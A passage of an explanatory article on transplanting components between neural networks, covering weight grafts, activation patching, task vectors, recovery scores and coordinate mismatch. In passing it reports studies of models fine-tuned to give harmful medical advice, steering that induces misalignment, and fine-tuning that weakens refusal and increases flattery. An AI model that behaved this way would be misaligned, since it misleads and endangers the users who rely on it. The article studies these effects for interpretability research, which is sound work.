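# Donor and recipient compatibility: how to interpret behaviour transfers between neural networks that fail or succeed

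## What does it mean to move a behaviour from one model to another?

A behaviour transfer is an experiment on two neural networks. One network, the donor, shows a trained behaviour, such as answering in German regardless of the question's language or giving reckless medical advice. The other network, the recipient, does not. A researcher copies part of the donor into the recipient, which is called a transplant, then runs the recipient and checks whether it now shows the behaviour. The copied part, called a component, can be anything from a stack of layers to a single list of numbers. The aim is usually to find out what inside the donor causes the behaviour.

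### What a language model consists of

Most of this work uses transformers, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token. That running vector, the residual stream, passes through the model from the first layer to the last. Each layer reads it, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, the step comes to

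stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream after layer 20 is the original token vector plus everything the first 20 layers added. Each layer receives only the total so far, with no labels showing which earlier layer added what. Training has fitted it to the totals that the earlier layers of its own model produce.

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query vector for the current token, compares it with a key vector at each earlier token, and takes an average of the value vectors that gives the best matches the most weight. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token position separately. Its hidden units are the neurons, and much of a model's factual recall seems to happen in the MLP.

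A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. Its activations, including the residual stream, are the numbers it computes from a particular input. Copying a weight matrix gives the recipient a computation to run on whatever its own layers feed in, while copying an activation gives it the result of a computation the donor ran.

The donor and recipient are often closely related, as when one is a fine-tune of the other. Developers make a fine-tune by taking a base model, already trained on a large body of text, and training it further on a narrower set of examples. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, write the fine-tune's weights as the base weights plus a difference, τ. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to fine-tune with less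 compute. It leaves each base weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, alongside it, so that a layer with input x outputs Wx + BAx. The rank is the narrow dimension of A and B. At rank 32, which Loos and Eberle used in *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), a square matrix 4,000 numbers wide needs 256,000 trained numbers, where full fine-tuning would adjust 16 million. LoRA is useful for transplants because everything the fine-tuning changed is in separate matrices, which a researcher can lift out.

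### Why transplant anything?

Comparing the two models directly would be easier, and researchers often do this, but the method, called model diffing, finds too many differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared a base Qwen model with a version fine-tuned to misbehave. It found the harmful advice, but also found that the base model explained complex things in a more structured way, with clearer transitions. Between two releases of Google's Gemini, the use of Markdown tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. These differences are real, but they may have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. Fine-tuning on harmless data can even shift safety behaviour as a side effect; Yoshida and colleagues list weaker refusal and more flattery of the user among the known cases.

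Comparisons of internals can also produce false positives. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction a model uses to represent a feature, and according to Barez and colleagues, some widely used tools cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. They give the example of a feature for "confessing previous faults" that appears in a fine-tuned model but not in its base model. Finding this feature does not establish that the fine-tuned model uses it.

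A transplant gives better evidence of what causes a behaviour because it changes one component and leaves the rest of the recipient as it was. If the behaviour then appears, the transplanted component caused it to appear, at least in that recipient.

### Kinds of transfer

- A weight graft copies trained parameters into the same place in the recipient, which then runs them on its own internal states. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, do this for one attention head or one neuron at a time, between a base model and a fine-tune that follows instructions better. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, switch the grafted weights on and off from token to token.
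- An activation patch copies values that the donor computed on an input. The textbook form uses a single model and two prompts, one that produces the behaviour and one that does not. In the version between models, both models read the same text. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) replaces the hidden states of one layer in one model with those of the other, and measures how far this shifts the preference for a good answer over a bad one.
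- Replacement of stored keys and values is an activation patch on a large scale. A model that writes text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a store, the KV cache, so as not to compute them again. Loos and Eberle let a LoRA fine-tune read the prompt, hand its store to the base model, and have the base model write the answer. They also run the exchange the other way round.
- Addition of a direction starts from the average difference between the donor's and the recipient's activations on the same prompts. The researcher scales this average and adds it to the recipient's activations while it runs, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) does with a fine-tune and its base. Nothing gets overwritten, and the same vector goes in whatever the input is.
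- Addition of a weight difference uses τ itself, fine-tuned weights minus base weights, which *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) and much other work call a task vector. Researchers add it, subtract it or scale it. Adding all of τ to the base it came from merely rebuilds the fine-tune, so the informative cases involve part of τ, a different strength, or a different recipient.
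- Training on the donor's outputs, or distillation, moves nothing from inside the donor. The recipient learns to match what the donor produces, and any change in its weights comes from its own training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the contrast with task vectors, which transfer knowledge by changing parameters directly.

### The recovery score

Most of these experiments report some version of one fraction, the recovery score:

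R = (transplanted recipient − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

Suppose the recipient shows the behaviour on 10% of prompts and the donor on 70%. After the transplant, the recipient shows it on 40%. The transplant closed 30 points of the 60-point gap, so R = 0.5. An R of 0 means the recipient's rate did not change, and a negative R means it moved away from the donor's.

R can also exceed 1. If a researcher adds a direction too strongly and the recipient goes to 85%, R is 75/60, or 1.25. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that an intervention may overshoot. A score of 1.25 is no better evidence than a score of 1 that the donor uses the component, and it is arguably worse, since the donor does not behave that way.

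A more common problem is a small gap. Loos and Eberle trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, and 7.2% of the fine-tune's answers were misaligned, against 0.0% for the base model. The base model reached 4.8% when it used the fine-tune's keys and values for every token. That gives an R of 0.67, but an error of one percentage point in the 4.8% would change R by 0.14. In the example with the 60-point gap, the same error changes R by less than 0.02. As the gap approaches zero, R becomes meaningless. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, which studies models that judge whether two texts share an author. One scoring method produced scores so close together that tiny changes became enormous percentages. For their main results, they instead counted how often the patched model still ranked the right text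 above the wrong one. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) takes a simpler approach and keeps only the pairs of prompts whose gap exceeds 0.5 on its measure.

R also depends on the scale. If the same 10%, 40% and 70% are the probabilities that a model gives to one particular answer, R is 0.5 when calculated from the probabilities and 0.59 when calculated from their log-odds. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends reporting several measures, including at least one that is roughly linear in the model's raw output scores (logits), because probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

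### Grafting as a test of where a skill lies: the work of 2023

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues used grafts to locate skills in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), and much of the later work refers back to it. Their main model, RoBERTa-base, has around 100 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. They fine-tuned it on 13 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. For each task, they then looked for a mask, which is a list of ones and zeros with one entry per parameter. The grafted model takes the fine-tuned value where the mask has a one and keeps the pre-trained value everywhere else. An optimizer searched for a mask with few ones that still did well on the task, starting from the parameters that had changed most during fine-tuning.

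In the runs with the larger training sets, masks of fewer than 8,500 parameters, about 0.01% of the model, kept at least 95% of the donor's accuracy on every task. Choosing parameters at random, or choosing those that had changed the most, worked much worse at that size.

The 95% is a share of the donor's accuracy, which makes the transfer look more complete than R does. On QNLI, a task with two possible answers, the donor scored 88.0% and the graft 84.7%, a ratio of 96%. If the untouched recipient scores 50% on this task, the rate expected from guessing, R is 0.91. On the sentiment task SST-2, the graft scored 92.4% and the donor 92.3%, so R is slightly above 1. That excess is noise, since the donor's own accuracy varied by about 0.3 points across training samples.

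Two of their other results affect what "where the skill lies" can mean. When they fine-tuned with AdamW, a different optimizer, small grafts performed well only if they also penalized the total movement of the weights. So whether a skill sits in a few thousand parameters depends on how the model was trained. They also trained a single model on eight tasks at once and scored each graft with the same fraction as R. The parameters they found for one paraphrase task, MRPC, helped with another, QQP, but those for QQP did not help with MRPC. A region that serves one task may therefore serve another, even if the reverse is not true.

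The few thousand grafted numbers cannot process a film review on their own. The pre-trained network around them, which makes up the other 99.99% of the model, supplies the knowledge of English and possibly a fair part of the knowledge of sentiment. The graft's score does not separate the contribution of the grafted numbers from that of the surrounding network.

### What a failure and a success leave open

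When a transplant fails, R is close to 0 whether the component does not carry the behaviour or the recipient is not compatible with it. Compatibility is the degree to which a recipient supplies the inputs that a component needs and can use its outputs. An attention head, for example, may work by picking up a pattern that earlier layers have added to the residual stream. If the recipient's earlier layers do not add that pattern, or represent it along another direction, a head that contributes to the behaviour in the donor will do nothing in the recipient. The transplant can also fail because the recipient's later layers do not use what the head adds.

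A successful transfer, with R close to 1, is also ambiguous. The component may be a localized mechanism, meaning that it produces the behaviour with only generic help from the rest of the network. It may instead trigger an ability that the recipient already had. For example, a base model trained on plenty of German text can already write German, so a transplant that makes it answer in German only has to trigger that ability. Loos and Eberle lean towards this explanation for the behaviours that transferred through their stored keys and values. Or the component may complete a mechanism that depends on distributed support, meaning contributions specific to the behaviour from many other parts of the recipient. Without that support, the component would do nothing. Comparing the two models beforehand does not settle which explanation is right because, as Barez and colleagues point out, failing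 to find a feature in the base model does not show that the base lacks any representation that could steer it towards the behaviour.

The difference between a localized mechanism and a trigger matters to anyone who wants to remove a behaviour. Deleting the mechanism removes the behaviour, provided that the model has no second copy elsewhere. If they delete only the trigger, the model keeps the ability, and a different prompt or a little more training may activate it again.

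## What can one success or one failure prove?

Suppose a donor was fine-tuned to end every answer with the number of words in the question. It gives the right number on 90% of prompts, so it scores 0.9. The recipient never adds a number, so it scores 0. A researcher suspects that one component is responsible, so she puts the donor's component into the recipient and the recipient's counterpart into the donor. Testing these two modified models and the two originals gives four scores.

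At least five arrangements inside the models are possible:

- The component is a self-contained mechanism. It counts the words and writes the number, and any model that can read a question and print digits will do as its host.
- The component needs other trained parts. It writes the number, but an earlier part of the donor does the counting, and the recipient has no such part.
- The component is redundant. It counts and writes, but so does a second component elsewhere in the donor.
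- The component is a trigger. Both models can already count words, and the component only adds the signal that starts the count.
- The component is self-contained, but the internal coordinates don't match. It looks for word boundaries along one direction of the residual stream, and the recipient represents them along another.

| Case | Donor intact | Donor with recipient's component | Recipient with donor's component | Recipient intact |
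|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained mechanism | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Needs other trained parts | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant component | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Trigger | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Self-contained, mismatched coordinates | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recovery score uses every column except the second. It is 1 for the self-contained mechanism, the redundant component and the trigger, and 0 for the other two. The reverse swap in the second column adds something, because only the donor with a redundant component keeps its 0.9. It also helps with a case that is not in the table, a component that plays no part in the behaviour, which would score 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0. (Even this pattern is not conclusive. A component with a backup in the donor and missing support in the recipient would produce it too.)

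The self-contained mechanism and the trigger have identical rows, as do the component that needs other trained parts and the component in mismatched coordinates. Testing on more prompts would only measure the same four numbers more precisely. Both explanations in a pair predict the scores equally well, so the scores don't change the odds between them. Someone who thought a trigger was three times as likely as a self-contained mechanism before the experiment should still think so afterwards.

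A transplanted component might count words itself, or it might only trigger the recipient's own ability to count. To tell these apart, the researcher has to know whether the recipient's own parts do the counting after the transplant. If the recipient cannot count words at all without the component, the component is not a trigger. If the recipient can count when asked, a trigger is more likely, but the component may still have brought its own counter, and the researcher needs a further control to find out which counter is running.

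We could distinguish the two failures by translating the component's inputs and outputs into the recipient's coordinates, without moving any other trained part, and checking whether the component then works. Moving the donor's neighbouring layers along with the component would not distinguish them, because it could fix both, by supplying the missing counter in one case and the matching coordinates in the other.

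In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish. They also reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half used wording that readers could take as stronger than the method allows, for example by describing a patching result as "the" circuit for a behaviour. The count is rough because it depends on how the annotators read verbs such as "encodes".

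*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) reports a transplant experiment whose first design could not distinguish between two explanations. The experiment moved internal states between runs on different inputs. The moved state might deliver the donor run's finished answer (relay), or the receiving run might combine that state with its own information to compute a new answer (recombination). In the first design, the output matched the donor's answer in 316 to 380 of 512 cases per run, but both explanations predicted that output in every one of those cases. A second design used inputs for which the two explanations predict different answers. In 1,994 informative cases, the main models gave the donor's answer 12 times and the recombined answer 1,969 times.

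### Necessity in the donor, sufficiency in the recipient

The second and third columns of the table report different tests. Putting the recipient's component into the donor tests whether the donor's own component is necessary there, while putting the donor's component into the recipient tests whether it is sufficient there. *How to use and interpret activation patching* uses two small circuits to explain why neither result implies the other. If an output needs both A and B, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring A does nothing while B is still broken. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the output back, and breaking only one has no effect. The component that needs other trained parts belongs to the first kind of circuit, and the redundant component belongs to the second.

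Redundancy of this kind occurs in trained networks. In one model in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), removing the second layer's attention left performance on a copying task largely intact. But when the model ran on a corrupted input, giving that attention the keys and values from the clean input restored normal accuracy. The attention was sufficient for the task but not necessary, so removal alone would not have shown its role.

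*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) found the opposite combination in experiments that moved activations between prompts within single models. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off five attention heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time problems by 1.875, making them about 6.5 times less likely. The largest loss on any other kind of prompt was 0.486, so the damage was fairly specific to clock-time problems. Restoring the leading head's activation in the same prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

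Quirke then moved that head's activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but an activation from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.338. The head mattered to the task, but moving its activation did not transfer addition, even partially. Across roughly half of the planned combinations of model and task, none of the heads tested gave a clean transfer. The method did recover some states that Quirke had reason to expect it to find, so it could detect some transfers, but these positive controls do not show that it would have detected every kind.

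A specific loss such as Quirke's is better evidence of necessity than just a 0 in the second column. If the donor's and recipient's coordinates differ, inserting any part of the recipient may break the donor, regardless of what the removed component did, so the researcher needs to check that the donor's other abilities survived the swap.

Swaps in both directions between a base model and its fine-tune can also give scores that don't fit the toy table. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports such swaps for two pairs of models. In the OLMo 2 pair, the base model scored −0.12 on the paper's measure and the fine-tune −0.50. Swapping the hidden states at the positions of the text the models had read changed little in either direction, at any layer tested. Swapping the states after the text, at layer 14, moved the base model to −0.59 and the fine-tune to −0.02, so each went past the other's original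 score. In the other pair, Apertus, a swap at layer 12 moved the base model to −0.48, although the fine-tune that supplied the states scored only −0.04. Part of that effect must come from combining the fine-tune's states with the base model, because the base model could not have inherited −0.48 from the fine-tune.

### Sufficient given what?

No component produces a behaviour on its own. Even the self-contained word counter needs a model to read the question and print the digits. "Sufficient" therefore means sufficient given the rest of the recipient and the prompts in the test. Sun and colleagues include this background in their wording when they say they test whether an activation from the fine-tune is sufficient in the base model's run on the same input.

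The philosopher J. L. Mackie worked out this idea for causes in general. In the main example of Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, experts decide that a short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have burned the house down. Nor was it sufficient, because without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place, there would have been no fire. It was a part that the fire could not do without in one particular set of conditions, and that set as a whole was sufficient. Mackie called this an *inus* condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In his notation, the result occurs if and only if

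(A and X) or Y

where A is the cause, X is whatever must accompany it, and Y covers all the other ways to get the result.

In a transplant, A is the donor's component. If the component needs other trained parts, X includes the missing counter. If the coordinates don't match, X includes the direction that the component reads. If the component is a trigger, X is the recipient's own ability to count. For the redundant component, Y is the donor's second counter, so removing A from the donor makes no difference.

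A successful transplant fits Mackie's account of what a controlled experiment can establish. Only A, the transplanted part, differs between the recipient before and after, and the result differs too, so A is at least an inus condition (an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition) for the result. Mackie adds that this reasoning does not show the shared factors to be irrelevant. Anything present in the recipient both before and after the transplant might still belong to X, the other factors needed alongside A, and these could include a distributed mechanism that the experiment does not reveal.

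Mackie allows that people may call some conditions predisposing and others triggering, but he considers it arbitrary to rank one as main and another as secondary if the result needed both. On his account, no fact settles whether a mechanism or a trigger is the real cause. That seems right about the word "cause", even if the distinction between mechanism and trigger still matters for removing a behaviour.

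In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied Pythia language models that have to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Early in training, the models prefer "John". Dahiya and Blondin took one attention head that lowers the model's preference for the repeated name in the fully trained model, and copied its parameters into an early checkpoint from the same training run. Across three model sizes, this recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement that full training brings. The copied parameters therefore made a large difference to the early checkpoint, but it still fell well short of the fully trained model.

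In another of their experiments, the same intervention had opposite effects at different stages of training. They replaced the internal state at the second "John" in the smallest model with the state from a similar sentence. This raised the model's preference for the correct name by 0.953 in the early checkpoint but lowered it by 4.123 in the trained model. A researcher who generalised from either checkpoint to the other would have got the state's role wrong.

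Mackie's account also needs a limit on which backgrounds count, which he calls the causal field. Someone looking for the cause of influenza in human beings can ignore that a proposed cause does not produce influenza in rats. Similarly, a failed transplant into a separately trained model may be only weak evidence against a claim that concerns only the donor and its base. But the researcher has to name the field before the experiment, because otherwise any failure could be dismissed as outside it.

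Backups are harder for Mackie's theory to handle. When two bullets pass through a man's heart at the same moment, neither meets Mackie's definition of a cause, and Mackie accepts that people are unsure what to call the cause. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) argues that a cause need only be indispensable in *one* set of true conditions sufficient for the result. If a prince smashes a jar with a throw while his grandmother is ready to smash it if he misses, his throw is still a cause, because a sufficient set can leave her out. By this definition, a component with a backup can be a cause of the donor's behaviour even though removing it doesn't change that behaviour.

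Strevens also replaces logical sufficiency with causal sufficiency, which requires the conditions to describe the process that actually led to the result. In one of his stories, the grandmother resolves to break the jar if it is still whole in ten minutes, and the prince breaks it before then. Her resolution guaranteed a broken jar but played no part in breaking it. If the prince had stayed away, the same resolution would have been a cause. The mechanism and the trigger pose the same difficulty because different processes give identical scores. Refining Mackie's definition further may not remove this difficulty. *Reductive INUS theory* gives an example in which even an unusually strict recent version of the definition cannot pick out a single causal structure from patterns of co-occurrence.

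### How much does a failure weigh?

A failed transplant does not show whether the component or the recipient is at fault. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem's general point that a failed prediction shows only that at least one hypothesis in a group is wrong. The more likely the component and recipient were to be compatible beforehand, the more the failure counts against the component.

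Suppose the researcher thinks the component is as likely to carry the behaviour as not. A recipient is incompatible if it lacks the necessary support or has mismatched coordinates. For simplicity, suppose also that a component that carries the behaviour always works in a compatible recipient and never in an incompatible one, that a component that does not carry it always fails, and that the recipient's compatibility is independent of whether the component carries the behaviour. A failure then multiplies the odds that the component carries the behaviour by the probability that the recipient is incompatible.

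| Prior odds of compatibility | Component carries the behaviour: before → after failure | Recipient is compatible: before → after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 50% → 9% | 90% → 82% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% → 33% | 50% → 33% |
| 1 to 4 | 50% → 44% | 20% → 11% |

In the first row, the probability of incompatibility is 0.1, so even odds become 0.1 to 1, a probability of about 9%. A failed experiment is strong evidence against the component if compatibility was almost certain, but only weak evidence if compatibility was doubtful.

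The independence assumption may be wrong. For instance, if a behaviour is spread through the donor, the suspected component is less likely to carry it alone, and a recipient is less likely to have the support it needs. Philosophers disagree about how far such calculations settle Duhem's problem. In *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), Strevens argued that the standard probabilistic solution begs the question and proposed an alternative. Fitelson and Waterman replied in 2005 that his alternative relies on an idealization that oversimplifies the problem.

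The prior odds need separate evidence, such as whether other components from the same donor work in that recipient. Without it, a researcher attached to a component can always blame the recipient. Such an explanation is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws, proposed an unseen planet, and found Neptune. Gershman (2019) uses this case to show that a rescuing hypothesis can lead to a discovery. However, the astronomers had also predicted where the planet would be. A researcher who blames incompatibility should likewise make a prediction, such as which change to the recipient would make the transplant work.

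## Why does a component fail in a model that was trained separately?

Two networks trained from different random starting weights can compute the same function but store its parts in different places. This is the coordinate mismatch from the word-counting example, and it should be most common between separately trained models. We can see how it makes a transplant fail by working through a small network by hand.

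### The same function in a different order

The donor takes two numbers and computes relu(x1) − relu(x2), where relu leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into 0. It has two hidden units. The first holds relu(x1) and has an output weight of +1, and the second holds relu(x2) and has an output weight of −1. The recipient has the same two units in reverse order, with output weights to match. For the input (3, 1), the models compute:

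| Model | Hidden units | Output weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 3, 1 | +1, −1 | 2 |
| Recipient | 1, 3 | −1, +1 | 2 |
| Recipient with the donor's first layer | 3, 1 | −1, +1 | −2 |

The donor and the recipient give the same output for every input, including this one. If only the donor's first layer is copied, the recipient's output weights subtract relu(x1) and add relu(x2), so the output changes from 2 to −2. The copied layer works, and the recipient has everything the layer depends on. Copying the output weights as well would restore the 2, but only by replacing the whole recipient with the donor, so reversing the donor's two units before copying them is the more informative repair.

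The same problem affects task vectors (fine-tuned weights minus base weights). Suppose fine-tuning doubles the donor's weight on x1, so that it computes relu(2x1) − relu(x2) and gives 5 for (3, 1). The task vector then only adds 1 to the weight from x1 to the first unit. But the recipient's first unit handles x2, so after the addition it computes relu(x1 + x2), which is 4, and the recipient's output is −4 + 3 = −1. The recipient's output was 2 before the addition and the fine-tuned donor's is 5, so R is −1. Adding the same change to the recipient's second unit instead gives an output of 5 and an R of 1.

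For a layer of any size, the rule is

W2 relu(W1 x) = (W2 Pᵀ) relu(P W1 x)

where W1 and W2 are the weights into and out of the hidden units, P is a matrix that reorders the units, and Pᵀ puts them back. It holds because relu acts on each unit separately. Even ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders. As Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, explain, the usual random starting weights favour none of these orders and gradient descent treats them all alike, so independent training runs end in different ones.

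### Rotated coordinates in transformers

In a transformer, the hidden units of each MLP can come in any order, and *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) notes that the order in one layer is independent of the order in the next. The residual stream can vary in more ways than this. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a researcher can rotate the whole stream without changing what the model computes, as long as every matrix that writes to the stream includes the rotation and every matrix that reads from it undoes it. The only other operation on the stream is a normalization step that rescales each vector by its size, which a rotation doesn't change. (This applies directly to RMSNorm. The older LayerNorm first has to be rewritten, with the neighbouring matrices absorbing the difference.) A feature that lies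 along one axis of the donor's stream may therefore be spread across hundreds of axes in the recipient's.

The hidden units of an MLP can't be rotated freely in this way, because relu can change the result. A quarter turn takes (3, 1) to (−1, 3), relu sets the −1 to 0, and turning the result back gives (3, 0), whereas relu without the rotation leaves (3, 1) unchanged.

Attention heads can have different weights and still compute the same output. Queries and keys affect the output only through their products, so we can apply any invertible matrix to the queries as long as we apply its inverse to the keys. The same holds for the value and output matrices. The order of the heads doesn't matter either, because the model adds up their outputs. One head can also be equivalent to two identical heads that each contribute half the output, so a donor head may have no single counterpart in the recipient.

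The part of the network that the researcher transplants determines which of these mismatches affect the result. A complete attention head includes its query, key, value and output matrices, so its internal coordinates still fit together. A complete MLP likewise keeps its hidden units matched to their output weights. But both read from and write to the recipient's residual stream, so a rotation between the donor's and recipient's streams affects any transplant of weights smaller than the whole model.

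Blending the weights of two separately trained models in varying proportions is one way to test how much of the difference between them is only a matter of coordinates. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), blends of the raw weights typically perform badly, but often work after a correction for symmetries in the weights. Theus and colleagues measured the loss barrier between two models, which is the most that any blend's loss exceeds the average of the two models' own losses, weighted in the same proportions. For small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 1.69 with the raw weights, 0.45 after reordering, and 0.00 once they also allowed rotations of the residual stream. For two small GPT-2-type language models, it fell from 4.35 to 1.58 and then to 0.41.

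Their search used the training loss, but it could choose only among transformations that leave each model's function unchanged, so it couldn't lower the barrier by training either model further. The remaining 0.41 could come from an imperfect search or from a real difference between the two language models. Both were trained on the same collection of books, so they are probably more alike than most donor-recipient pairs.

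### Task vectors on a different base model

Researchers study this problem partly because people who fine-tuned an old base model would like to reuse that work when the developer releases a new one. Most of the experiments use versions of CLIP, which classifies images by matching them to text labels and so has some accuracy on a task before any fine-tuning.

Adding the old task vector directly to the new base model can reduce its accuracy. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, using two CLIP models with identical architectures and different training images. Across eight tasks, the recipient's average accuracy was 62.19% before the addition and 54.24% after it. Fine-tuning the recipient directly gave 92.88%. Using that figure in place of the donor's score gives an R of −0.26. The effect varied a lot by task. Accuracy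 fell from 50.05% to 20.33% on photographed house numbers but rose from 65.79% to 72.09% on handwritten digits.

*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* reports that naive addition had almost no effect between models trained on the same two image collections. The average over five tasks was 54.4% before addition and 54.8% after. This is probably because the study multiplied each task vector by a factor chosen on validation data, and even a harmful vector does little damage when the factor is small enough. Son and colleagues added the vector at full strength.

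The simplest repair is permutation matching. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) compare the weights of the two base models, without using any data. They pair up attention heads by their singular values, which summarize how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs and don't depend on the order of its rows. They then reorder the units within each pair of heads and within each MLP to make the weights as similar as possible, while keeping each layer's output in the same order as the residual stream it joins. Finally, they apply the reordering to the task vector and add the result to the recipient.

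On satellite images, the recipient started at 49.02%. Naive addition lowered its score by 7.62 points, while adding the reordered vector instead raised it by 4.95. On house numbers, naive addition lowered the score by 22.00 points and the reordered vector raised it by 3.64. That is a 25.64-point improvement over naive addition, but most of it is damage avoided. The donor's fine-tunes scored well above 95% on both image tasks, while the repaired recipients stayed below 55%. On the text task QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same, naive addition lowered the score by 8.29 points and the reordered vector raised it by 6.50.

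A more flexible method is to rotate the task vector before adding it to the recipient. In *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025) learn a matrix U for each layer and add UᵀΔW U to the recipient, where ΔW is that layer's part of the task vector. A penalty keeps U close to a pure rotation. They tested this on two smaller image models, with a donor trained on YFCC100M and a recipient trained on LAION400M. Across eight tasks, average accuracy was 51.81% for the unmodified recipient, 51.48% after adding the task vectors without rotation, and 71.90% after adding the rotated vectors.

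Fine-tuning the recipient directly gave 72.88%, only about one point more. But this used the same 100 images per task that Kawamoto and colleagues used to learn the rotations, so the gap to full fine-tuning is probably larger. They also chose each U to minimize errors on labelled examples of the task, so some of the 20-point gain may come from what U learned rather than from the task vector.

Bilinear alignment, the method of Son and colleagues, uses separate rotations for a layer's inputs and outputs. The reason lies in how fine-tuning changes a weight matrix. Each step of gradient descent changes it by

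−η gᵀx

where x is the layer's input, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and η is the step size. A task vector is a sum of such products, so one side of it is in the coordinates of the donor's inputs and the other in those of its output gradients. Son and colleagues run both base models on the same few labelled examples. They calculate the rotation R_in that best maps the donor's inputs onto the recipient's and the rotation R_out that does the same for the gradients, then add R_outᵀ τ R_in to the recipient. Both rotations come from a formula, so this requires no training.

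Before the rotation, the two base models arranged the images similarly relative to one another, but their activation vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, as one would expect from similar representations in different coordinates. Rotating the input side brought the vectors much closer together but did not make the task vector work. With 100 examples, aligning only the inputs gave an average of 61.18%, below the untouched recipient. Aligning only the outputs gave 70.45%, and aligning both gave 79.66%.

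*Gradient-Sign Masking* uses gradient-sign filtering, which does not change the coordinates. The method computes the recipient's gradient on a few labelled examples to find whether increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower the loss. It then keeps the entries of the task vector that match those directions and sets the others to zero. With one example per class, this raised the average over the five CLIP tasks to 64.45%, compared with 94.73% for direct fine-tuning. Between two versions of the language model T5, with 50 examples per class, it reached 58.48%, compared with 42.12% for naive addition and 89.40% for direct fine-tuning.

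A random filter left the CLIP recipient at 54.50%, so the gradient information matters. It is less clear how much the donor contributes. A variant that took the sign of every entry from the recipient's gradient and only the size from the donor did almost as well as the original method, at 64.18%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples averaged about 59.9%, so the sizes in the donor's task vector seem to help. But the direction of the variant's update came from the recipient and the labels, not from the donor's task knowledge.

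Son and colleagues also ran most of these methods on their own pair of models, so the results can be compared directly. The table includes THESEUS, an earlier gradient-free method that aligns a layer's input and output activations.

| Method | Labelled examples per class | Average accuracy | Gain over naive addition | Gap to direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive addition | 0 | 54.24% | 0 | 38.64 |
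| Untouched recipient | 0 | 62.19% | 7.95 | 30.69 |
| Permutation matching | 0 | 63.74% | 9.50 | 29.14 |
| Activation alignment (THESEUS) | 5 | 68.88% | 14.64 | 24.00 |
| Gradient-sign filtering | 5 | 70.83% | 16.59 | 22.05 |
| Bilinear alignment | 5 | 80.00% | 25.76 | 12.88 |

Bilinear alignment has an R of 0.58 here, compared with 0.05 for permutation matching. Bilinear alignment improved from 75.51% with one example per class to 80.00% with five, so at least some of the remaining gap probably comes from poorly estimated rotations.

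### Story blocks in models trained on code

A weight graft between separately trained language models can fail at a single boundary. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 models with the 12-layer (or 12-block) architecture of GPT-2 small. Five models learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories, and the others from Python, C, assembly code or machine code. All used the same tokenizer, so a given sentence became the same tokens in every model.

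The behaviour in this study is how well a model's activations predict human brain responses. Parra gave the models sentences that people had read in a brain scanner, then fitted a regression from the activations to the brain responses. The score is the correlation r between predicted and measured responses on held-out sentences. On a set of 243 sentences, the story models averaged 0.122 across their blocks, the code models 0.069, and untrained models 0.064.

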